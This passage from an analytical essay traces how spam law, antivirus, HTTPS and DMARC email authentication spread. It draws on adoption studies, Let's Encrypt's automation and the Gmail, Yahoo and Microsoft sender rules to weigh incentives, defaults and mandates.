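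Spammers mostly ignored the CAN-SPAM Act. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* cites figures from the email security firm MX Logic, which found that no more than 7% of spam ever met the Act's requirements and that the share never reached 1% in the Act's third year. Kigerl (2010), in *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act*, found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam sent and received. Compliance with two of the three rules Kigerl checked didn't change after the Act, and compliance with the third fell.

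Kigerl later looked at 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013. An article for the LSE (2015) plots the monthly counts, which show no obvious change when the Act took effect. But when Kigerl compared the counts with news reports of prosecutions, fines and detentions, spam did seem to respond to enforcement. A summary of that work, *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (2015), says that detention deterred spammers and fines did not, since many earned enough to pay. If this is right, the Act had some effect on the rare occasions when the government used it to jail people. But the method can only show a correlation, and many other things changed over those fifteen years.

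The FTC gave more credit to the Act. It reported to Congress in 2005 that better technology had reduced the spam reaching inboxes and that vigorous enforcement had deterred spammers. But the FTC was assessing its own work, and when asked to compare the Act with the technology, one of its officials said it was "very difficult to parse out" the two effects, according to the trade magazine Chief Marketer.

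The Act may also have helped filters a little. Graham noticed in 2002 that spammers who wanted to look legitimate were already adding boilerplate to satisfy state laws, and that filters could easily recognize it. *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act*, an expert's report to the FTC, similarly concludes that the Act makes unwanted mail easier to block if the sender complies. With compliance as low as MX Logic found, this can't have affected much spam. The Act probably did more to make ordinary marketers include an unsubscribe link, which is useful but doesn't stop fraud. The large mailbox providers later set rules for bulk senders, including authentication, that put more pressure on marketers than the Act did.

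### Antivirus, from paid product to part of Windows

Botnets like Storm use infected computers to send spam that other people's filters have to catch. Antivirus software therefore protects strangers as well as its owner, but the owner had to buy it. Companies such as McAfee and Symantec began selling it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, usually with a subscription to updates, because a scanner relies on an up-to-date list of known malware. By the early 2000s AVG, Avast and others were giving basic versions to home users for free, hoping that some would pay for more.

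Antivirus buyers had trouble telling good products from bad ones. If a computer shows no sign of infection, the antivirus may have stopped every attack, there may have been no attack, or a virus may be running unnoticed. Anderson and Moore explain how this affects a market using an example from the economist George Akerlof. In his example, a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers might offer $1,500, but owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars stay on sale and the price falls toward $1,000. Independent laboratories test antivirus products, which helps, but most households probably don't read the results.

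Sellers of fake antivirus programs exploited the same ignorance. A web page would pretend to scan the visitor's computer, display a list of infections, and offer to remove them for a fee. After the victim paid, the infections disappeared from the list, just as they would with a real product. In 2008 the FTC accused one group of tricking more than a million people into buying such programs. The fraud worked because real antivirus companies also scan computers, warn about threats and ask for money. It was most likely to fool people who were worried about viruses and wanted protection.

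Microsoft had its own reason to protect Windows computers, since people tended to blame Windows for viruses. In 2006 it began selling OneCare, a subscription product, for about $50 a year. In 2009 it replaced OneCare with Microsoft Security Essentials, which was free to anyone with a genuine copy of Windows. Starting with Windows 8 in 2012, it built antivirus into the operating system and turned it on by default. The built-in program, Windows Defender, normally turns off if the owner installs a rival product and turns back on if the rival's subscription runs out.

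Microsoft measured infections with a tool that it ran every month on hundreds of millions of Windows computers to remove common malware. It reported that in the second half of 2012, computers without up-to-date antivirus were about 5.5 times as likely to be infected as those with it. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because people who keep their antivirus current may be more careful in other ways, and some malware turns antivirus off after infecting a computer. The comparison also leaves out malware that the tool couldn't recognize. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain entirely by careful habits.

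In the same data, about 24% of computers had no up-to-date protection, even though Security Essentials had been free for three years and other free products for longer. So a free tool that protects its owner immediately, without anyone else's cooperation, can still fail to reach about a quarter of its potential users. Some owners had presumably let a trial subscription lapse without noticing, and others didn't know they needed protection. Windows 8 provided it by default, so they no longer needed to know. Dourado might count this as a success for markets because Microsoft, like the owner of the bar, bore some of the cost of its customers' infections and acted on its own initiative. But it depended on Microsoft changing the default, and few other companies could have done that for so many people at once.

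Kaspersky complained to competition authorities in Russia and the European Union in 2016 and 2017 that Microsoft was using Windows to push out other antivirus makers. It dropped the complaints after Microsoft agreed to changes. Microsoft's free antivirus was widely installed, but it was not the best. In late 2012 the German testing laboratory AV-Test declined to certify Security Essentials because it missed too many new threats, a finding Microsoft disputed. Even a mediocre scanner was still an improvement for households that would otherwise have had no protection.

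## HTTPS, and the view that free tools and browser defaults can move everyone

Unlike antivirus software, which first protects the computer it is installed on, HTTPS mostly protects a website's visitors rather than the owner who installs it. If defenses spread only when they protect whoever installs them, most owners would never have adopted HTTPS, and for about twenty years most didn't. But between 2015 and about 2020, the share of pages that Chrome users loaded over HTTPS rose from under half to nearly all. People who hold the second view take this as proof that owners don't have to care much about a defense, as long as someone makes it free and changes what happens when they do nothing.

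Bucknall and colleagues give a recent version of the argument. They credit the spread of HTTPS to free tools, browser warnings and the federal deadline, and suggest an equivalent of each for the servers that AI agents connect to. Somebody could scan and certify those servers automatically and for free. The standard software kits could alert users whose agent is about to connect to an uncertified server, and large firms or government agencies could insist on certification for critical ones. They add that these measures can't help until somebody has defined the security features, many of which are still missing.

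### What a certificate proves

When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, the website's server sends it a certificate containing the site's name, an expiry date, the site's public key and the signature of a certificate authority. Only the site should hold the matching private key. The browser checks the name, the date and the signature, and makes the server prove that it has the private key. The browser and server then agree on a new key and use it to encrypt the rest of the visit. Someone watching the network can usually still see which site the visitor has reached and roughly how much data passes, but can't read or alter the pages.

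Anyone can start a certificate authority fairly easily, according to ACM Queue, a computing magazine, but browser makers decide whether browsers trust it. If a site signs its own certificate, or uses an authority the browser doesn't recognize, the visitor gets a warning instead of the page.

This gives browser makers power over the authorities and, through them, over websites. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, announced that from March 15, 2027 Chrome will stop trusting one common type of authority key, as part of a faster move to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. Sites that depend on such a key have just over three months to get a new certificate before Chrome starts showing their visitors a full-page warning, and no law sets this deadline.

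The cheapest certificates prove only that whoever requested them controls the domain. For more expensive ones, the issuer also checks business records. Researchers found that visitors didn't notice the difference, and the main browsers have since stopped displaying it.

### Twenty years as an optional extra

Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it was a published standard by 2000. Card companies required merchants to use it, but a site that took no cards had little reason to pay for a certificate.

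In 2015, a basic one-year HTTPS certificate from the five largest sellers cost $178 on average, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). The site owner also had to prove control of the domain, install the certificate, configure the server to use it, and renew it every year or so. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports that owners also had to find every image or script that their pages still loaded without encryption, because browsers might block these and break the page.

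In a 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite, only 45% of HTTPS certificates were correctly configured, and about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors couldn't open the site. Owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse. Browsers showed an alarming warning for an expired certificate but none for a site that had never used HTTPS, so a site whose owner had tried to set up HTTPS could look less safe than one whose owner hadn't.

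A lower price alone didn't solve this. From 2011 a certificate authority called StartCom gave free certificates to non-commercial sites but charged to cancel them. In 2014 a bug called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many sites, and owners who had StartCom's free certificates had to pay to cancel them.

HTTPS had a big advantage over defenses that get stuck below a tipping point, because every major browser already supported it. The first site to adopt it got a working encrypted connection with nearly all its visitors. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a rival system from 2012 in which a domain's owner vouches for the site's key through signed records in the internet's directory of names. Browser makers and site owners each had no reason to adopt DANE until the other group did, so hardly anyone adopted it. Because HTTPS needed no such coordination, making it cheaper and easier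 could persuade site owners to adopt it one at a time.

### Pressure from several sides

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. Some large services already encrypted their traffic, including Gmail, which had done so by default since 2010. The leaks made it embarrassing not to, and Yahoo began encrypting its mail service by default in January 2014.

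Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results in August 2014. It called this "a very lightweight signal", but site owners care so much about their ranking that even a slight advantage may have persuaded some to switch. In June 2015 the White House budget office required federal websites to use HTTPS. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, opened to the public that December.

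Browser makers reserved new features for encrypted sites. Service workers, which let a website keep working offline, run only on HTTPS sites. In April 2016 Chrome stopped sharing visitors' locations with unencrypted sites. The major browsers also support HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, only over encrypted connections, so HTTPS could make a site faster as well as safer.

Browsers later began to penalize unencrypted sites. In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn users about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords. In July 2018 Chrome started labeling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

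Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS rose from around 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to about 95–99% around 2020, with the ranges reflecting different operating systems. But at least seven factors encouraged adoption within about five years, so the growth curve can't show which of them mattered.

### How Let's Encrypt removed the work

Engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had been working on automatic certificates separately from a group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization. The two groups joined forces in 2013 and founded a nonprofit to run the new authority.

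Browsers and phones don't trust a new certificate authority at first, and a newly approved one can take years to reach most Android phones. The founders of Let's Encrypt considered buying an established authority's trusted key, which would have cost between $1 million and $8 million. Instead, they persuaded IdenTrust, an authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted, to vouch for theirs. Let's Encrypt certificates then worked in nearly every browser from the first day.

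A program on the website's server does everything the owner once had to do. With the most common method, it gets a certificate in six steps:

1. The program registers with Let's Encrypt by sending a public key.
2. It asks for a certificate for a domain, such as example.com.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string of characters.
4. The program puts the string in a file at an agreed address on example.com.
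5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the string is there, whoever is asking probably controls the site.
6. The program sends the public key that it wants certified, and Let's Encrypt signs the certificate and sends it back.

No human takes part on either side. An attacker who can redirect traffic on its way to the site can pass the check by answering in the site's place, a problem Aas and colleagues say they had not solved. The certificates last only 90 days, which makes renewing by hand annoying and pushes owners to let the program do it.

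Let's Encrypt could afford to give certificates away only because it issued them automatically, with no employee handling them. It spent about $3 million in 2018, most of it from corporate sponsors. At the average 2015 price, that would have bought about 17,000 certificates. Making certificates free also made automation much more useful, since a program can't renew a certificate if the credit card on file has expired.

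By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined. Most sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS.

Many owners of websites with Let's Encrypt certificates probably never decided to get one. About 200 hosting providers, companies that keep other people's websites on their servers, had built Let's Encrypt into their services. About half of all domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through cPanel, a control panel that many hosts give their customers. One company, which owns hosting brands such as Bluehost and HostGator, accounted for 27% of the publicly reachable names. Aas and colleagues caution that many large hosts leave the choice to their customers. They estimate that the biggest providers that automatically gave every customer a certificate accounted for only 34% of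 Let's Encrypt names, though that is still tens of millions of names.

### Which lever moved whom

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) measured HTTPS use in the middle of this change, using data from Chrome and Firefox and scans of websites. The results depended heavily on what was counted. Suppose Alice and Bob both search for cats on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted pages. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so only one of her ten page loads is encrypted. Bob goes back to Google after every result, so about half of his are. American Chrome users on Windows loaded 63% of pages over HTTPS in February 2017, or 77% counting moves within a page, such as clicking through Facebook.

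Encryption already covered a majority of desktop browsing in the United States by the stricter count too. That was more than a year before Chrome labeled every unencrypted page "Not secure", so the blanket label can't have caused the first half of the rise, though site owners who knew it was coming may have switched to HTTPS early.

Small sites were far behind the top ones. In a list of about a million sites, the share that offered HTTPS rose from 30% in April 2016 to 40% in February 2017, but the share that sent visitors to the encrypted version by default rose only from 5% to 10%. That left 30% of sites with a working certificate where a visitor who followed an ordinary link could still end up on an unencrypted page. Among 100 top sites outside Google, the share with HTTPS on by default rose from 24% to 44% in a year.

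Felt and colleagues attribute HTTPS growth among top sites to public demand and to features that require HTTPS, and among small sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. They didn't test either explanation, but both are plausible, because $178 is trivial for a company with millions of visitors, while a hobbyist might well have refused to pay it.

Other evidence also suggests that the two groups moved for different reasons. No site in the top 100 used Let's Encrypt until 2019, and in Firefox data from that year its certificates secured less than 4% of new encrypted connections. The share of Chrome page loads over HTTPS had roughly doubled by then. The Firefox figure comes from people testing early versions of the browser, who may browse differently from everyone else, and it leaves out any pressure that a free rival put on other sellers and hosts. Still, with a share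 that small, Let's Encrypt can have directly accounted for only a small part of the increase.

Aas and colleagues looked at sites that stayed among the million most visited from 2015 to 2019 and were using Let's Encrypt by the end. Of these, 75% had previously had HTTPS through another certificate authority. Switching probably saved them money and work, but it didn't encrypt anything new.

The same paper tracks which certificate authorities about 141,000 long-popular sites used. The number without HTTPS fell from about 62,000 in 2015 to 20,000 in January 2019, so at least 42,000 adopted it. Only about 30,000 of the 141,000 sites used Let's Encrypt at that point. Even if all of them had been new to HTTPS, more than 11,000 others must have got their first certificates elsewhere. Some of those certificates were probably free too. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, began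 including certificates with its free plan in 2014, more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened.

Mirian and colleagues looked for traits that correlated with HTTPS among the same kind of sites in August 2017. About 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest of the top million. A site's age had almost no correlation with adoption. Cost and whether the hosting company offered free automatic HTTPS did correlate with it, especially for less popular sites. An owner who wants HTTPS may choose a host that offers it, so this doesn't prove that the offer caused the adoption. But when a host switches on HTTPS for everyone, existing customers get it whether or not they wanted it, and their adoption is hard to explain by the owners' motivation. These cases seem to me the best evidence in this history that a default can get people to adopt a defense that benefits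 them little.

The federal mandate's effect is the hardest to assess. The mandate covered a small part of the web, but Mirian and colleagues scanned their million sites with a program that its developers had first used to check US government websites.

HTTPS use also varied by country. In February 2017, Chrome users on Android loaded 57% of pages over HTTPS in the United States, but 26% in Japan and 34% in South Korea, even though the browser was the same and site owners there could get the same free certificates. Felt and colleagues didn't know why, but suggested that culture, old technology or law might explain it.

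### The last few percent

HTTPS growth stopped just short of 100%. 9to5Google (2023) reported in August that a "stubborn 5-10%" of traffic was still unencrypted. According to Thompson and colleagues, the biggest remaining source is private addresses, such as the 192.168.0.1 that many people type to set up a home router. Millions of routers share that address, so it has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share of page loads from 95% to 98% on Windows and from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux.

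Much of the rest is invisible to visitors. A link may lead to an unencrypted address that immediately forwards to an encrypted one, so the "Not secure" label never has time to appear and nobody complains to the site's owner. An attacker could still hijack the unencrypted first step. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic, and Thompson and colleagues write that switching wasn't especially hard for many of them, but they had never given it attention.

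Google responded by making the browser stricter. In July 2021 the Chrome team announced an optional mode that would show a full-page warning before opening an unencrypted site. In the passage Willison (2021) quotes, the team said only that it would "explore" making this the default. In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues announced that Chrome 147 would turn the warning on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen enhanced protection, and that Chrome 154 would turn it on for everyone in October 2026.

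As planned, Google turned the warning on by default in Chrome 154, which began reaching desktop computers on September 22, 2026, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (Mado no Mori, 2026). On October 21, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that all users had it. Chrome now asks permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS. If the user agrees, it asks again only if they stay away from the site for at least two weeks. Private addresses are exempt, and users can turn the warning off.

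Chrome asks users for permission before opening an insecure site, and Google says it is the first browser to do this by default for everyone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes Google's early figures, in which nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more.

Chrome's strict default became bearable only because nearly every site had already moved to HTTPS, so the order of events matters to anyone hoping to copy it. DeBlasio and colleagues explain that while much of the web was unencrypted, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the experience of using it. If Chrome had asked permission for every unencrypted site in 2015, it would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have learned to click through or changed browsers. A hosting company's default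 avoids this problem because visitors to its customers' sites don't notice anything, and it worked on sites that had no encryption at all.

### Encrypted phishing

The harm HTTPS has prevented is hard to measure, because nobody can count the passwords that eavesdroppers failed to steal. Its effect on phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into handing over passwords or card numbers, is easier to see. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, many with certificates from Let's Encrypt.

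A certificate proves that its holder controls a domain, so a criminal who registers a lookalike of a bank's address can pass the automatic check as easily as an honest owner can. Criminals also face the same pressures to adopt HTTPS, since they don't want browsers to show "Not secure" next to a fake bank's name. Free certificates probably made some scams more convincing, because people had heard for years that a padlock in the address bar meant a site was safe. But phishing was common long before free certificates, and the share of phishing sites with HTTPS doesn't show whether more people fell for them.

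Some critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse phishing sites. For a time, Let's Encrypt checked domains against Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous pages, before issuing certificates, but it later stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that an authority can't see what a site will publish once certified, and that its only sanction is to cut off the whole domain, so a major news site could lose its encryption because of one malicious advertisement. They think browsers are better placed to act because they see the page itself and can warn about that page alone.

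Browser makers did change the signal that had misled people. Once most sites used HTTPS, browser makers could stop showing a reassuring symbol for it and instead flag the sites without HTTPS. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon.

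## Email authentication, and the view that private requirements bring compliance without protection

Mailbox providers have much the same power over people who send email as browser makers have over websites. In 2024 and 2025 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft used it to make businesses that send a lot of mail set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and many domain owners complied. But the three companies accept a DMARC record that requests no action against forged mail, and about half of the owners who publish a record publish that kind. People who hold the third view expect private requirements in general to work this way, with everyone doing only what the gatekeeper checks.

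### One forged message under three policies

Every email has two sender addresses. Readers see the one inside the message, and mail servers use the other much as a post office uses the return address on an envelope. To pose as support@example.com in an email to a customer, an attacker can put that address inside the message and one at their own domain, such as attacker.example, on the envelope.

The customer's mail server first runs SPF, which looks up the servers allowed to send for the domain in the envelope address. The attacker owns that domain and has listed the sending server, so the message passes. The customer's server then looks for a DKIM signature. A missing signature proves little, and the attacker may have added a valid one using a key for attacker.example. A forged message can therefore pass both checks.

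DMARC connects these results to the address the customer sees. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current specification, describe the test, which here goes as follows:

1. The server takes the domain from the visible address, example.com.
2. It looks for a DMARC record for that domain in the internet's directory of names. If the owner hasn't published one, the test ends.
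3. It notes which domains passed SPF or DKIM, in this case only attacker.example.
4. It compares them with example.com. A subdomain such as mail.example.com normally counts as a match, though the owner can insist on an exact one.
5. One match is enough to pass. Here nothing matches, so the message fails.

The server's next step depends mainly on the policy that the owner of example.com has chosen. If the policy is "none", the server handles the message as if DMARC didn't exist, so it reaches the customer's inbox unless a spam filter catches it. If the owner has given an address for reports, the provider will probably send a summary of the failures within a day or so, and the owner can then warn other customers. If the policy is "quarantine", the message goes to the spam folder. If it is "reject", the server refuses the message, and the customer never sees it.

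Providers don't have to follow the owner's policy. Herr and Levine tell them never to reject a message because of the policy alone, and to treat the policy as a request to quarantine if they know nothing else about the message. They concede that few providers do this in practice.

Owners can also weaken a strict policy by accident. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, in *From Matrix to Metrics*, point out that if an owner sets the policy to "reject" for example.com but "none" for its subdomains, an attacker can invent the subdomain support.example.com and send mail from it. Long SPF lists cause a similar problem. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, examined 12 million domains and found that 34.7% let more than 100,000 internet addresses send mail for them. An attacker who can use one of a domain's listed addresses passes SPF for that domain, and therefore DMARC as well.

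### What DMARC cannot catch

Mail from a lookalike domain such as examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, passes every check if the attacker has set up the domain's records. An attacker can also write "Example Support" in the name field in front of an unrelated address. This works well when a mail program shows only the name. Herr and Levine put both tricks outside DMARC's scope.

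DMARC doesn't help against a hijacked account either. If an attacker steals an employee's password and logs in, the company's own servers send and sign the message. A pass means only that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain, not that the message is honest.

Nobody knows how much fraud relies on the exact domain forgery that DMARC covers. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, across 24,768 complaints, according to Azad (2026), writing for the DMARC company DMARCguard. But that total also includes fraud through hijacked accounts and lookalike domains, so DMARC could have stopped only some of it, even if every domain had enforced it.

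### From 4.6% to a majority of popular domains

DMARC's developers published it in 2015, when about 1% of the million most visited domains had a DMARC record. Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, found that the share had risen to 4.6% after about two years. They contacted the email administrators of 4,000 popular domains to ask why adoption was so low. Nine answered, which is too few for statistics, but their answers are informative.

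Hu and colleagues also tested eight of the nine administrators' mail systems. Seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, which protect an administrator's own users. Only three published both SPF and DMARC records for their own domains, a step that mostly protects other people's users. One administrator explained that an email provider has good reason to want others to set up SPF but little reason to do it itself. Two pointed out that nobody penalized domains without records, whose mail normally arrived anyway.

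Another administrator was waiting for more people to join. Waiting makes little sense for a domain owner, because DMARC barely has the kind of tipping point found in Ozment and Schechter's model. A DMARC record is the kind of public notice that Bob needed to know whether Alice authenticates her mail. If the big mailbox providers check DMARC, the first bank to publish a policy of reject stops exact forgeries of its address at those providers, even if no other bank has a record. The weak incentive to publish explains low adoption better than a lack of critical mass.

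Google gave senders a stronger incentive in two steps. In 2022 it began to require some form of authentication on all mail sent to Gmail. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that Gmail users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. In October 2023 Google announced stricter rules for anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. From February 2024 these bulk senders had to use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Yahoo introduced similar authentication rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

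All three companies accept a DMARC policy of "none". Microsoft recommends "reject", while Google and Yahoo say "none" is enough to start with. They also recommend reports but don't require them.

The new rules greatly reduced unauthenticated mail. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Google told Forbes the rules had cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024. If that came on top of the earlier 75% fall and Google measured both the same way, more than nine tenths of unauthenticated mail had gone. Valimail sells DMARC services and has an interest in good news, but the numbers are Google's. They don't show how much fraud fell, because some unauthenticated mail came from honest senders who hadn't set anything up, and a scammer can authenticate mail from a domain they own.

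In November 2025 Google began to enforce the rules more strictly. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google can now permanently reject messages that break them, as well as delay them. But the permanent error codes listed there are for mail that fails SPF or DKIM, travels unencrypted, or comes from a server without proper directory entries. A bulk sender with no DMARC record risks slower delivery and loses access to Google's help with delivery problems, so DMARC is among the less strictly enforced rules.

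The rules also cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, not the business accounts Google hosts for companies. An accounting clerk who gets a message forged in the chief executive's name is probably reading it in a business account, and the forger needs to send only one message, far below the rules' threshold of 5,000.

### Published but not enforced

Every day from April to December 2025, Länge and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology scanned the DMARC records of the 100,000 most popular domains on a standard research list. Earlier studies usually looked only at the main policy. Länge and colleagues also checked the policy for subdomains, whether the owner applied the policy to all mail or only a percentage, and whether the owner had asked for reports.

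At the start, 55.0% of the domains had a valid record. Another 0.6% had a broken one, often because the owner had separated the parts with commas or spaces instead of semicolons, and sometimes because of a misspelled policy such as "quarantinei". The valid records divided as follows:

| What the settings mean for forged mail | Owner gets reports | Owner gets no reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
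| Delivered as usual | 35.7% | 15.5% | 51.2% |
| Treated inconsistently | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Sent to spam | 17.0% | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| Refused | 23.8% | 2.9% | 26.7% |

So 51.2% of the valid records gave recipients no protection. Länge and colleagues recommend that domain owners have forged mail refused and also receive reports. The share of all 100,000 domains that did both rose from 13.1% to 14.8% in eight months. At that pace, it would take about fourteen more years to reach half, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. Recipients need only the refusal, since the reports go to the owner. Counting every domain set to refuse forged mail, with or without reports, the share was already 14.7% at the start.

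Owners are supposed to use "none" temporarily, while they find and fix mistakes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Azad, says most organizations report being able to move on after about six to eight weeks. In the Karlsruhe data, 19,625 domains began the study receiving reports but taking no action against forged mail. By December, about 2,200 of them, or 11%, had moved to sending forgeries to spam or refusing them while still getting reports. If most owners had been using "none" as a two-month stage, far more of them would have moved on within eight months.

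Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, counted DMARC records across the million most popular domains in July 2026. Of the 458,467 domains that published one, 46.9% enforced it, with a policy of quarantine or reject for all mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. Owners loosening their policies could explain the fall, but so could new publishers starting with a policy of none.

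The most common record in Berezin's data contains only the version number and a policy of "none", with no address for reports, so it blocks no mail and gives the domain's owner no information. Counting a variant without the final semicolon, about 91,000 domains publish it, a fifth of all those with a record. Berezin thinks the owners copied a starter record to satisfy a checklist and never looked at it again. This is hard to prove, but it fits the identical wording.

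Azad's scan of 5.5 million domains in February 2026 found that 30.4% published a DMARC record and 12.8% enforced one. Adoption was low because the list included many more obscure sites. But in all three counts, between 42% and 49% of the owners who publish a record enforce it, though the Karlsruhe figure includes those who do so inconsistently.

Many domain owners were already stopping at a DMARC policy of none before Google and Yahoo introduced their sender rules. Länge and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which almost 75% of DMARC records had that policy, though the samples differ, so the improvement since then is uncertain. The rules led many more owners to publish DMARC records but gave them no new reason to adopt a stricter policy.

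### Why owners stop at none

An owner who enforces DMARC risks losing their own mail, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be fooled. Organizations often don't know who sends mail for them. One university administrator told Hu and colleagues that departments buy services such as email marketing tools without telling the central IT office. If the university switches its DMARC policy to reject before finding all of these services, mail from the ones it missed starts to bounce. Herr and Levine write that an owner may need to read reports for many months to be sure that nothing is missing.

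Legitimate mail can fail authentication even if the domain owner has done everything right. Suppose a bank writes to a customer at an alumni address, and the university's server forwards the message to the customer's real mailbox. The forwarding server isn't on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails, although the DKIM signature usually survives. Mailing lists cause more failures because they often add a footer to each message, which breaks the signature as well. If the sender's policy is reject, subscribers' mail servers may refuse the message, and the list software may then treat their addresses as dead and unsubscribe them. Trammell expected false alarms like these to make people switch a defense off, but here owners avoid them by never adopting the defense.

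For this reason Herr and Levine advise against a policy of reject for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. They say an owner who wants it anyway should first spend at least a month at none, then an equally long period at quarantine. So part of the gap between adoption and enforcement is deliberate, and 100% at reject would be the wrong target. The advice doesn't apply to domains that send only receipts or bank statements, or no mail at all. Over the past ten years, mailing list software has adapted by replacing the author's address with the list's address.

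Small operators have a different problem. A reader who runs mail servers for family members commented on Berezin's article that Google already sends much of their mail to spam. The reader feared that quarantine would make this worse, though it might help, and had no time to process the reports. Berezin replied that quarantine is safer than it feels and that a free program can read the reports after an evening of setup. Berezin is probably right, but an evening is a lot to ask of a hobbyist whose mail mostly gets through.

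In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published Herr and Levine's DMARC specification as a proposed standard. The 2015 version had been only informational. The new one drops the option of applying a policy to a percentage of mail, adds a testing mode, and lets owners set a policy for subdomains that don't exist. SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* suggests that formal status may prompt more organizations to adopt DMARC. Berezin's count came only two months later, too soon to show whether it has. Old records remain valid, so domain owners with a policy of "none" don't have to change anything.

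### What the sender rules achieved anyway

Defenders of the rules can say that starting with a policy of "none" is good engineering. Länge and colleagues recommend it, provided the owner turns on reports. In their data, 2,160 domains changed their records at least once and ended the study with the recommended setting. Only 19% of these had gone straight there from having no record, and most had published a weaker one first. A rule that gets owners to publish a record may therefore lead to enforcement later, although the 11% who moved on in eight months suggest that this happens slowly.

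The number of domains that enforce DMARC has also grown a great deal. Berezin's figures imply that about 215,000 of the top million enforced it in July 2026, while in 2015 only about 10,000 had any DMARC record. Among domains with a record, the share that enforces DMARC looks flat partly because so many other owners have published records without enforcing it.

Authentication also helps the recipient's spam filter, even when the domain owner requests no action. When a message passes DMARC, the provider knows which domain is responsible for it and can judge it by that domain's past behavior. A spammer can still authenticate mail from a new domain, but can't use the reputation of an old one. Kumaran says that the 2022 rule helped Gmail block billions of malicious messages more precisely, though Google hasn't separated the rule's effect from that of other improvements to its filters.

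Google can also penalize bulk senders whose visible address doesn't match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM, which is the test DMARC uses. Google lists spam placement and rejection among the penalties and doesn't limit them to domains with a strict policy. For large mailings, then, Google may be doing some of the enforcement that domain owners haven't requested. This suggests that a DMARC record with a policy of none can still be useful, but the penalties do little against a scammer who sends a few carefully chosen messages to company accounts.

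### A mandate with a second deadline

The US government tried a stronger requirement on its own agencies. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued *BOD 18-01*, a binding order to civilian federal agencies. Within 90 days, each agency had to publish SPF and DMARC records for its domains, with a DMARC policy of at least "none" and an address to receive reports. Within a year, it had to change the policy to "reject". DHS described "none" as a temporary setting that is meaningful only with reports. Agencies had to report their progress every 30 days, and DHS scanned their systems to check it.

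About 20% of agencies used DMARC in some form when DHS issued the order, according to Federal News Network (2018). More than half later implemented it fully, according to a count by the email security company Agari, reported in SecurityWeek's *DMARC Fully Implemented by Half of U.S. Government Agencies*. SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018) reports that many others were late. Agari sells DMARC services, but anyone can look up a domain's record, so a false count would have been easy to expose.

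Even with the missed deadline, agencies did much better than popular domains in general, of which about 15% had a policy of reject in 2025, a decade after DMARC appeared. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit by Congress's watchdog, also judged that DHS's orders had often been effective. It criticized DHS for not consistently checking agencies' self-reports, which is less of a problem with DMARC because its records are public. These figures measure enforcement and don't show whether fewer people fell for forged government mail.

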